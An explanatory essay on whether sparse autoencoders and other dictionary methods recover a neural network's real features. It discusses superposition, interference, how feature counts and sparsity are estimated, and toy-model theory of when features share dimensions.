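# Predicting when sparse dictionary methods will recover a neural network's real features

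## What is being predicted

Sparse dictionary methods describe each data point as a combination of a few entries from one long list, the dictionary. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Researchers hope the entries correspond to the larger network's features, which are the properties of an input that it represents, such as a sentence being in French or a picture containing a dog. Whether they do depends partly on quantities that one could try to estimate beforehand, like the number of features and how rarely each one occurs. The question is how well those quantities predict when the entries will match the features, since they sometimes don't.

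### Features as directions

A neural network processes an input layer by layer. Each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation vector, which the next layer takes as input. The length of the list is the layer's width. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses vectors of 512 and 1,024 numbers, from two small language models. One can picture each vector as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

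Some of the vector's numbers, or neurons, can be interpreted individually because each responds to a single recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) revisits the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

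In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) instead treated a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors that need not line up with any neuron. Part of the evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) similarly added an image model's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum approximated the vector for a picture containing both.

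Written out, this is the additive feature model. If there are $n$ features, with values $f_1, \dots, f_n$ on a given input and directions $\mathbf{w}_1, \dots, \mathbf{w}_n$, the activation vector is

$$\mathbf{h} = f_1\mathbf{w}_1 + f_2\mathbf{w}_2 + \dots + f_n\mathbf{w}_n .$$

An absent feature has value zero and adds nothing to the sum. A feature's value may be a very complicated function of the input, such as whether a picture contains a dog, as long as the activation vector is a weighted sum based on the feature values. This is an approximation for trained networks, and it fits some concepts badly. For example, language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes up two dimensions.

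The formula allows $n$ to exceed the width. A space of $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $m$. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

The price is interference. Take two arrows of length one, 60 degrees apart, one for "French" and one for "dog". To read a feature off the activation vector, project the vector onto that feature's arrow. An input in French with no dog in it gives an activation vector equal to the French arrow. Projecting it onto the French arrow gives 1, as it should. Projecting it onto the dog arrow gives the cosine of 60 degrees, 0.5, although there is no dog. For directions of length one the general formula is

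$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \cos\theta_{ij} ,$$

where the left-hand side is the projection onto feature $i$'s arrow, $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the arrows of features $i$ and $j$, and the sum is the interference. A threshold somewhat above 0.5 would remove the phantom dog. But suppose a third feature also lies 60 degrees from "dog", and is active together with "French". The two halves add up to 1, and this readout cannot tell the result from a real dog. This is why sparsity, the condition that few features are active at once, matters so much to everything that comes later. Interference isn't always harmful, though. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress lists of words from real text, and found that when features tend to occur together their overlap can help: the presence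 of "December" contributes to the correct reconstruction of "Christmas".

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though Elhage and colleagues offered superposition as an explanation of polysemantic neurons and people often treat the two as one phenomenon. If two features lie on perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and the features don't interfere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to argue for defining superposition in terms of directions rather than neurons. Cammarata now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model in which researchers first studied polysemantic neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap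 (2026) find that neurons in language models fire on unrelated inputs but contribute two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer does hold more features than dimensions, the classical methods for finding directions in data are of limited use, since principal component analysis and its relatives return at most $m$ of them. A sparse autoencoder can return more. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, the latents, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation vector from them:

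$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(U\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{c}.$$

Here the matrices $U$ and $D$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are all learned. The function $\sigma$ is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either off or positive. The decoder has the same form as the additive model, with latents in place of features. Each column of $D$ is a direction in activation space and serves as an estimate of some $\mathbf{w}_i$.

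In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| ,$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of latent activity, and the researcher sets the exchange rate $\lambda$. The columns of $D$ have a fixed length, since otherwise training could shrink the latents, lengthen the columns to compensate, and escape the penalty for free. A known drawback is that the penalty also pushes down the values of latents that ought to be active. The TopK version does without it: the encoder keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero. Either way, the average number of active latents per input goes by the name L0.

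This loss does not include the true features. Training compares $\mathbf{h}$ with $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ and limits the activity of the latents, so any agreement between the columns of $D$ and the $\mathbf{w}_i$ can only arise indirectly.

Five quantities recur in attempts to predict when a sparse dictionary method will recover a network's real features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated artificial activation vectors from the additive model, so all five are known exactly. The last column gives their values for one of the experiments, in which features fire independently.

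| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Plascencia's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | number of features that could be active across all inputs | 256 |
| $m$ | width of the activation vector | 64 |
| $p$ | firing rate: the probability that a given feature is active on an input | 1/32 |
| $k$ | number of features active on one input, on average | 8 |
| $M$ | dictionary size: the number of latents | 256 |

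When all features share one firing rate, $k = np$; when they don't, $k$ is the sum of the individual rates. In a trained network, only $m$ and $M$ are known for certain, because people chose them. The number of features $n$ cannot be inferred from the dictionary size $M$. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million ever fire, and even those may overlap or duplicate one another. Notation varies between papers. Plascencia writes $n$ for the width and $m$ for the number of features, Shi and colleagues use $d$ for the number of features, and in Cunningham and colleagues $M$ is a weight matrix.

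### Four questions

"Will a sparse autoencoder work on this model?" bundles together several questions with different answers:

1. Does the model put features in superposition?
2. Can the features' values be read back from the activation vector, by someone who knows the directions?
3. Do the data determine the directions, for someone who doesn't?
4. Does a dictionary trained in practice find them?

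A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. For example, it is easy to construct superposition in which the feature values are not readable. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, a projection followed by a ReLU recovers all three values exactly, because the interference on the other two is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. If all three are active with equal values, their vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from an empty input. Prieto and colleagues avoid the problem by making recoverability part of their definition of superposition. For forecasting, it is more useful to treat superposition and recoverability separately, because different statistics are relevant to each.

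Feature directions can also be undetermined even when the feature values are readable. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an example with coloured shapes that is easy to put into numbers. Let a layer of width two represent four features: blue as $(1,0)$, red as $(-1,0)$, square as $(0,1)$ and circle as $(0,-1)$. Every input shows one object with one colour and one shape, so the activation vector is one of the four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. There are more features than dimensions, but anyone who knows the directions can read colour and shape perfectly from the signs of the two coordinates.

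Two different dictionaries reconstruct the four points exactly, so someone who doesn't know the directions can't choose between them by reconstruction error. One has the four directions above and uses two latents of value 1 for each point. The other has four diagonal directions, one each for "blue square", "blue circle", "red square" and "red circle", and uses a single latent of value $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. A sparsity penalty favors the diagonal dictionary, whether it counts active latents (1 against 2) or adds up their values (1.41 against 2).

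Changing the data can reverse this result. Suppose a fraction $q$ of inputs show only a colour or only a shape. The original four directions then have an average L1 penalty of $2 - q$, while the diagonals still have a penalty of 1.41 on every input. The dictionary with separate colours and shapes therefore has the lower loss once $q$ exceeds about 0.59. One could measure $q$ before training anything and use it to predict which dictionary will have the lower loss.

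Even when the training objective favours a dictionary, training may not find it. Klindt and colleagues use the mathematics of compressed sensing to argue that sparse coding can in principle recover sparse features from superposition. Plascencia trained 200 sparse autoencoders on data of the kind in the table, most of them with some features that fire only when a partner does. A run counted as a success if every true feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 (1 would mean identical directions). No run succeeded, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. Across the ten settings, the typical true feature's best match had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73, and the codes were roughly 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing.

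Dictionaries can miss features even when the data determine their directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave the dictionaries the correct size and L0. In one version of the data, TopK autoencoders recovered nearly all of the features, so the data must have contained enough information to find them. Three other popular designs recovered almost none, while explaining 67 to 73% of the variance in the activations.

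### Two meanings of "real"

So far "true feature" has meant a factor that generated the data. Klindt and colleagues state this view most explicitly. In their account, a set of underlying variables, such as whether an elephant is present, is sampled, and some process turns them into an image. They admit that positing such a process is somewhat controversial outside artificial data. "True feature" can also mean a unit that the network itself uses, in that later layers compute with it. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They wrote with the last one in mind, which is closer to this second meaning, though they called it slightly circular.

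A dictionary can match the factors that generated the data without matching the units the network uses, and vice versa. If the process that generates the coloured shapes picks one of four kinds of object, but the network's later layers read colour and shape separately, the diagonal dictionary matches the generating factors exactly but not the network's units. If the process instead picks colour and shape independently, and a later layer responds only to particular combinations, the diagonal dictionary matches the network's units but not the generating factors. The activation vectors could be identical in both cases. The difference is in the downstream weights, which a standard sparse autoencoder does not use.

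The Apollo post gives a second example, in which the extra structure comes from the network's own arithmetic. Ten neurons together approximate the square of a number, and the next step reads only the direction in their ten-dimensional space that carries the answer. The other nine dimensions hold by-products of the calculation. A dictionary trained on those activations cannot separate the answer from the by-products, and many of its latents might still look interpretable because they respond to the same subtask.

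The setting determines which meaning a researcher can test. With artificial data, the generator is known and there is often no network that uses the features, so recovery can only mean a match with the generator. With a language model, nobody has a list of the generating factors, but researchers can alter or remove a direction and observe the effect on the output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) suspected that ordinary sparse autoencoders learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. They trained an alternative that tries to preserve the model's output when its reconstruction replaces the original activations. In one comparison, as Shi and colleagues report it, the ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around a single direction along which the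 activations vary a great deal, while a version trained on the output and on later layers' activations used two. Disrupting that direction anywhere after the first token barely changed the model's output.

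## Which statistics can be measured before a dictionary is trained

A forecaster knows the width $m$ and the dictionary size $M$ but has to get the number of features, the number active at once and the firing rates from other sources. The forecaster also needs to know how unevenly features fire and which ones tend to occur together.

### Width

Even the width depends on where in the network it is measured. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, carries a vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) points out that this vector has the same number of dimensions after every layer. But inside each layer, a feed-forward network expands the vector into a longer list of hidden neurons before shrinking it again. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained small transformers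 to forecast time series. The weather model has 64 dimensions in its residual stream and 128 in its hidden layer, so 100 features would need superposition in the residual stream but not in the hidden layer.

The hidden layer and the residual stream may also represent different features. Elhage and colleagues expect the activation function applied separately to each hidden neuron to encourage features to line up with neurons, whereas the residual stream has no special axes of this kind.

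### Three meanings of input dimensionality

The size of the input can mean three different things. One is the count of raw values, such as the pixels of an image or the 16 consecutive measurements in each patch of Yıldırım's time series. Another is the intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can locate a data point among all the points that occur. Photographs of a cup on a turntable have thousands of pixel values, but they all lie along a single closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. The third is $n$, the number of features. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the input is a list with one value per feature, so its length equals $n$ by construction. We therefore can't apply a result from those models to an image network by substituting the number of pixels for $n$.

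The three can be far apart. Suppose that a network receives a single number, a temperature $x$ between 0 and 100 degrees. The raw count is 1 and so is the intrinsic dimension. But three ReLUs make a detector for temperatures near 37:

$$g_{37}(x) = \text{ReLU}(x-36) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-37) + \text{ReLU}(x-38).$$

This function is zero up to 36, rises to 1 at 37, falls back to zero at 38 and stays there. Using one such function for every whole degree from 1 to 99 gives 99 features. If all temperatures are equally likely, each feature is active on 2% of inputs, and about two are active at a time. A linear network couldn't do this, because everything it computes from $x$ is a multiple of $x$ plus a constant. With nonlinear functions, the number of input values doesn't limit the number of features.

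A low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply few features, since the thermometer has dimension 1 but 99 features. Yıldırım argues that a task solvable by one layer with a residual stream as narrow as 16 has "very low intrinsic dimensionality", and connects this to there being too few features to need superposition. Yıldırım infers the low dimension without measuring it, and even if the inference is right, the task could still have many features.

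### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

Researchers often do measure the intrinsic dimension of activation vectors, usually from the distances between neighbouring points. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of many dimensions, volume grows so quickly with radius that the two distances are nearly equal. The TwoNN estimator uses this, and a common form of it is

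$$\hat{d} = \frac{1}{\text{average of } \ln(r_2/r_1)} .$$

If the second neighbour is typically 5% further away than the first, the estimate is about 20. If it is twice as far away, the estimate is 1.4.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension in language models are far below the models' widths. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, or 1 to 3% of the width. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds values orders of magnitude below widths of more than 3,500, using samples of 10,000 passages, each 100 words long.

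An estimate of "about 20" does not necessarily mean that about 20 features are active. In the additive model, if $k$ features with continuously varying values are active and their directions are linearly independent, the activation vector can move in $k$ directions without any feature switching on or off. But the estimator can detect this only if neighbouring points have the same active features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes that active features are far fewer than neurons, neurons far fewer than features, and features far fewer than the possible patterns of active features. For example, there are about 400 trillion ways to choose 8 active features out of 256, so if features fire independently, a sample of 10,000 points will almost certainly not contain two with the same pattern.

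Dimension estimators can also fail because they assume that the points are independent random draws. *IdEst* (2026) placed points evenly along a helix, which has dimension 1, and TwoNN's estimate went to infinity as the sample grew. This happens because an evenly spaced point has one neighbour on each side at almost the same distance, which makes the logarithm in the denominator of TwoNN's formula almost zero. Estimates also depend on the choice of inputs. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, found that shuffling a prompt's tokens raises the estimate.

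*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) makes the most damaging criticism of this family of estimators. They fall far short of the true dimension when it is high, and they can also mislead when used to compare layers. The layers of almost all networks can stretch distances only by a bounded factor, so the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, yet the estimates rise in the early layers of every model the paper examined. For language models the true dimension is zero, because text comes in discrete tokens and the possible activation vectors therefore form a countable set. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over directions, which may be useful to know but is neither $n$ nor $k$.

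### The number of features depends on the list

Features can be counted only after someone defines what counts as a feature. Suppose the earlier example of coloured shapes now has 100 colours and 100 shapes, with one object per input. If the features are colours and shapes, there are 200 of them, two are active at a time, and each fires on 1 in 100 inputs. If they are combinations such as "blue square", there are 10,000, one is active at a time, and each fires on 1 in 10,000 inputs. Both lists again reproduce the activation vectors exactly.

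To predict whether a dictionary will find a network's features, we need to know how sparse those features are. The central difficulty is that their sparsity depends on which list of features is correct, and the dictionary is supposed to supply that list.

Elhage and colleagues had no ground truth, so they assumed that features are sparse and generated sparse data. They reasoned that most positions in an image don't contain a horizontal edge and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. These examples make sparsity plausible but don't give a number for it. The exact number of features, $n$, mattered little in their toy model, as long as all features were alike and $n$ was much larger than the number of hidden dimensions, $m$. A rough guess at $n$ may therefore be good enough for some purposes.

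A researcher can also write the list of features by hand, by naming some concepts, labeling inputs with them, and training a supervised probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activation vector. Counting the labels gives the firing rates. This works best in domains like board games, where a program can label every position. Shi and colleagues report that in chess models, probes scored 0.98 on a measure of how well a method captures properties of the board, while dictionaries trained on the same activations scored 0.48. So a hand-written list can include features that a dictionary misses.

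A list of readable concepts gives only a lower bound on $n$, since the network may represent things that nobody thought to label. If a single decoder could read more than $m$ concepts to a stated accuracy, that would be direct evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues found no such count for any trained network. A count below $m$ would prove little, because the list could be incomplete or the probes too weak.

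Synthetic data come with an exact list of features, but it is uncertain whether real activations resemble the synthetic ones, and this is hard to check without knowing the real features.

### Active features per input

The L0 of an existing dictionary cannot be used to measure $k$, because it depends heavily on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses. In Yıldırım's results for the electricity data, dictionaries of 1,024 latents had an average L0 of 0 at the strongest penalty, then 2.4, 32.6 and 176.1 as the penalty fell by a factor of ten each time, even though the activations came from the same models throughout. A wrong penalty can also spoil the features that a dictionary learns.

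Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, start instead from the length of the activation vector. If the feature directions have length one and are perpendicular, the squared length of $\mathbf{h}$ equals the sum of the squared feature values. If they overlap, with cosines of at most $\varepsilon$ in size, then

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2}{1+\varepsilon(n-1)} \;\le\; \sum_i f_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|\mathbf{h}\|^2}{1-\varepsilon(n-1)} ,$$

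where the upper limit holds only if $\varepsilon(n-1)$ is below 1. Unfortunately it never is when features outnumber dimensions. A classical result, the Welch bound, says that $\varepsilon$ is then at least $\sqrt{(n-m)/(m(n-1))}$. For 256 features in 64 dimensions this is about 0.11, which makes $\varepsilon(n-1)$ at least 28. So in superposition the guarantee has no upper limit at all.

The estimate is typically more accurate than in the worst case, because interference of random sign mostly cancels. Lee and colleagues use it to choose how many latents fire on each input, and their autoencoders reconstruct about as well as leading designs with a hand-tuned number. But even a perfect estimate of the sum of squares wouldn't determine $k$, the number of active features, since a sum of 8 could come from eight features of value 1 or two features of value 2.

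### Firing rates and correlations

When a feature corresponds to a single word, counting that word in a corpus gives the feature's firing rate. These rates are very uneven, and some predictions about language models depend on how steeply they fall from common to rare words. It is much less clear how to estimate the rate of a feature like "legal language" or "the speaker is being sarcastic", which doesn't correspond to any one word. Corpus frequencies also describe the text rather than the network, which may not represent a property even if it is common in the text.

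Measuring how often rare features fire takes a lot of data, even with perfect labels. Estimating a firing rate of one in a million to within about 10% requires roughly 100 occurrences, or about 100 million tokens. Correlations are harder to measure because two independent features that each fire on one token in a thousand fire together on only one in a million, and 10,000 labelled concepts make about 50 million pairs.

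The covariance matrix of the activation vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together, can be computed without labels. It has $m$ rows and $m$ columns, so it can reveal at most $m$ independent directions, however many features there are. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) encountered this limit in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* when they tried to use eigenvalues to identify features that always occur together.

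### The effective feature count

Bereska and colleagues' main proposal is a way to count features without a list. They train a sparse autoencoder, add up each latent's activation over many inputs, and compute its share $s_i$ of the total over all latents. The effective feature count is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{m} .$$

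They take $\psi$ above 1 as a sign of superposition. If four latents have equal shares, $F$ is 4. If the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, $F$ is about 3.4, because the weaker latents contribute less. In a layer of width two, an $F$ of 3.4 gives a $\psi$ of about 1.7.

Suppose a second autoencoder, trained on the same layer, splits the largest latent into two with a share of 1/4 each. $F$ rises to about 4.8 and $\psi$ to 2.4, though the network is the same. Bereska and colleagues also found that $F$ depended on the autoencoder in practice. On a network with 64 hidden neurons, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew if the L1 penalty was at least 0.1, but kept growing at a penalty of 0.01. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

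In 100 toy models that squeeze 20 features into five neurons, values of $F$ from trained autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with values computed from the toy models' own weights. This supports using $F$ for comparisons, though the counts themselves could still differ. A second test used transformers compiled from short human-readable programs, so that the computation was known. A model that reverses a sequence had 45 dimensions as compiled but an effective count of 12. Its performance degraded and then collapsed when it was compressed below 12 dimensions, so $F$ seems to track something necessary for the network's performance in this case.

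$F$ is harder to interpret for a language model. In one layer of the small model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents fire, but the paper's text gives $F$ as 5,600. A figure caption gives 10,000 for what appears to be the same layer. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing values of $F$ obtained with identical settings rather than reading them as literal counts. They also note that the formula treats features as independent.

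The more basic problem for forecasting is that $F$ requires a trained dictionary. If the latents are mixtures of the true features, $F$ counts the mixtures. It could still help someone who has trained a small dictionary decide which layer to train a large one on, but it can't provide $n$ for a forecast made before any dictionary is trained.

The table gives the status of each quantity for a trained network whose features nobody knows.

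| Quantity | Status | Where the number comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width $m$ | Measured | The architecture | Differs between sites in one model |
| Raw input values | Measured | The input format | Puts no limit on $n$ |
| Intrinsic dimension | Estimated | Distances between neighbouring points | Biased, and not a count of features |
| Number of features $n$ | Assumed | Readable labelled concepts give a lower bound | Depends on the list of features |
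| Active features $k$ | Assumed | Vector length gives a rough guide | Depends on the list and on feature values |
| Firing rates, labelled concepts | Estimated | Counts in a corpus | Rare concepts need very large samples |
| Firing rates, all features | Assumed | Extrapolation from words or labels | Unlabelled features may differ |
| Correlations, labelled concepts | Estimated | Joint counts in a corpus | Most rare pairs hardly ever occur |
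| Correlations, all features | Assumed | Extrapolation from labelled pairs | Activation covariance cannot separate more than $m$ directions |
| Effective feature count $F$ | Estimated, after training | Latents of a sparse autoencoder | Changes with dictionary size and penalty |

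## When a model will put features in superposition

Once we have rough values for the number of features, their firing rates and the width of a layer, we need to predict which features the layer will represent and which of those will have to share dimensions. A feature that the layer drops has no effect on the activation vectors, so no dictionary trained on those vectors can find it.

### The toy model

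Most of the theory starts from a small network that Elhage and colleagues trained to squeeze a list of feature values through a narrow layer and then restore it. The list has $n$ entries. Each entry is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. As in the additive feature model, the network turns these values into an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$, whose width $m$ is smaller than $n$. It then reads each feature back along the feature's own direction:

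$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_i).$$

Training adjusts the directions $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the biases $b_i$ to minimise the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat{f}_i)^2 ,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets the price of an error on feature $i$. In a real network, a feature's importance would be roughly how much it helps with the task.

Without the ReLU, the network minimizes its loss by representing the $m$ most important features in perpendicular directions and dropping the others. Any extra feature would overlap with the existing ones, and in a linear network the interference would increase the loss at least as much as representing the feature would reduce it. With the ReLU, if two features point in opposite directions and only one is active, the interference on the other is negative, so the ReLU removes it completely. A negative bias can also remove small positive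 interference, but it shrinks the outputs for active features too.

How much a network gains from superposition depends on how sparse the features are. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and dropped the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

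### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, and we can work it out by hand. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance $I$. Elhage and colleagues compared three candidate solutions. The losses below assume that a dropped feature's output is set to the feature's average value, $p/2$, and that the other biases are zero.

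| Solution | Loss |
|---|---|
| Keep the first feature, drop the second | $I\,(p/3 - p^2/4)$ |
| Keep the second feature, drop the first | $p/3 - p^2/4$ |
| Represent both, in opposite directions | $(1+I)\,p^2/6$ |

Dropping a feature adds its variance, multiplied by its importance, to the expected loss. If two features are stored in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. The activation is then the difference between their values, and both outputs are off by the smaller value. For two values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller is 1/6 on average.

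For rare features, the loss from dropping a feature is therefore proportional to $p$, and the loss from sharing is proportional to $p^2$. If both features have importance 1 and each is active 10% of the time, dropping one adds about 0.031 to the loss and sharing adds about 0.003.

The best of the three outcomes depends on the second feature's importance and the firing rate. At a firing rate of 10%, the network should drop the second feature if its importance is below about 0.06, give it the whole dimension if its importance is above 17.5, and otherwise have the two features share it. At a firing rate of 50%, sharing is best only if the importance is between 2/3 and 3/2. Above a firing rate of 4/7 (about 57%), sharing is never best.

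Elhage and colleagues also trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance, and found the same three regions with abrupt boundaries between them. The comparison of the three candidates is exact, but it may leave out better solutions. Shi and colleagues point to a comment by Tom McGrath on the original paper that describes such a solution for the version without biases. When both features are important and often active, their directions can line up so that the layer records only their sum, and correlation can't be the reason because the features are independent.

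With more features and dimensions, we need a way to measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. Elhage and colleagues use

$$D_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{\mathbf{w}}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)^2} ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}_i$ is $\mathbf{w}_i$ scaled to length one and the sum includes $j = i$. A feature perpendicular to all the others has $D_i = 1$. In an opposite pair, each feature has $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. For three directions in a plane at 120 degrees, the cosines are $-1/2$, so each feature has $1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3$, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions of the plane. In general, the shares can never add up to more than $m$, as Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*.

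In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, each feature's share of a dimension clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which are solids with eight corners. Opposite pairs were the usual arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were at least partly peculiar to their model, and a different toy model by Scherlis and colleagues produces one large group of overlapping directions instead of many small ones. I therefore put more weight on the three outcomes than on the shapes.

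Small differences in how often features are active can determine whether a network represents one of them. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active 5% of the time, and made one progressively rarer. The other four moved towards it until it was about 2.5 times rarer than they were. The best solution then switched abruptly to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature dropped. Training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so they trained each network several times and kept the best result. Even a correct calculation of the optimum may therefore not predict what a single training run produces.

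### The fourth-moment threshold

How sparse do features have to be before sharing pays? Scherlis and colleagues answered this exactly for a network with quadratic neurons, which computes something from its features instead of restoring them. The target is a single number, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its importance. The network has to approximate this sum with fewer squaring neurons than there are features. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

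$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \left(\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)^2 , \qquad \kappa = \frac{E[x^4]}{E[x^2]^2} .$$

The first sum penalises features that the network represents too weakly or too strongly, and the second penalises interference. The kurtosis $\kappa$, or normalised fourth moment, sets the relative weight of the two sums. It is large for a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it, so sparse features reduce the relative penalty on interference.

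The threshold is a kurtosis of $\kappa = 3$, the value for a normal distribution. Above 3, each additional fraction of a dimension helps a feature less than the one before, so a network can do better by spreading a dimension over several features. At 3 or below, returns do not diminish, and an optimal network can give the $m$ most important features a dimension each and drop the rest. Even above 3, only features of comparable importance share dimensions. The most important feature in a sharing group can be at most $(\kappa-1)/2$ times as important as the least important.

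Take a feature that is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise uniformly distributed between $-a$ and $a$. Its mean is zero, as the theorem requires, and its fourth moment is

$$\kappa = \frac{p\,a^4/5}{(p\,a^2/3)^2} = \frac{9}{5p} .$$

At a firing rate of 90%, $\kappa$ is 2 and sharing doesn't help. At 10%, $\kappa$ is 18, and features can share if their importances are within a factor of 8.5 of each other. Sharing can help only when the firing rate is below 60%.

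The zero-mean requirement matters because the features in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues are never negative and have a mean of $p/2$. If we subtract the mean before computing the moment, $\kappa$ at a firing rate of 10% falls from 18 to about 16.3, and the threshold moves from 60% to about 41%. Even the corrected threshold hasn't been proven for their model, which has a different activation function and loss. Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). In most cases they saw abrupt all-or-nothing allocation for dense features and sharing for sparse ones, but the exact boundaries differed from model to model.

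All of these limits are firing rates of tens of percent. A feature like "this text is about Martin Luther King" fires far less often, so if a layer has more such features than dimensions, both toy models predict some superposition. It is harder to predict how many of the features will fit.

### The critical width

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied this in much larger versions of the toy model, with up to 65,536 features. All features have the same importance and, at first, the same firing rate. The values of active features are uniform between 0 and 2, so their mean is $\bar{v} = 1$ and variance is $\sigma_v^2 = 1/3$.

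At small widths, the trained networks split these identical features into two groups, one with vector lengths around one and the other with lengths close to zero. Guo, Liu and Gore call this partial representation. As the width increases, more features join the first group until the network represents all of them, which is full representation. The critical width $m^*$ is the smallest width at which the vector lengths no longer form two groups.

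Superposition is present on both sides of this transition. Suppose a network gives $m$ features a dimension each and drops the rest. It can always add another feature by pointing it opposite an existing one. As in the two-feature case, this removes an error proportional to $p$ and adds one proportional to $p^2$. This proves that a network with $n > m$ and no superposition is never optimal when the features are independent and rare enough. The trained networks represented more than one feature per dimension at every width, with the highest number near the transition.

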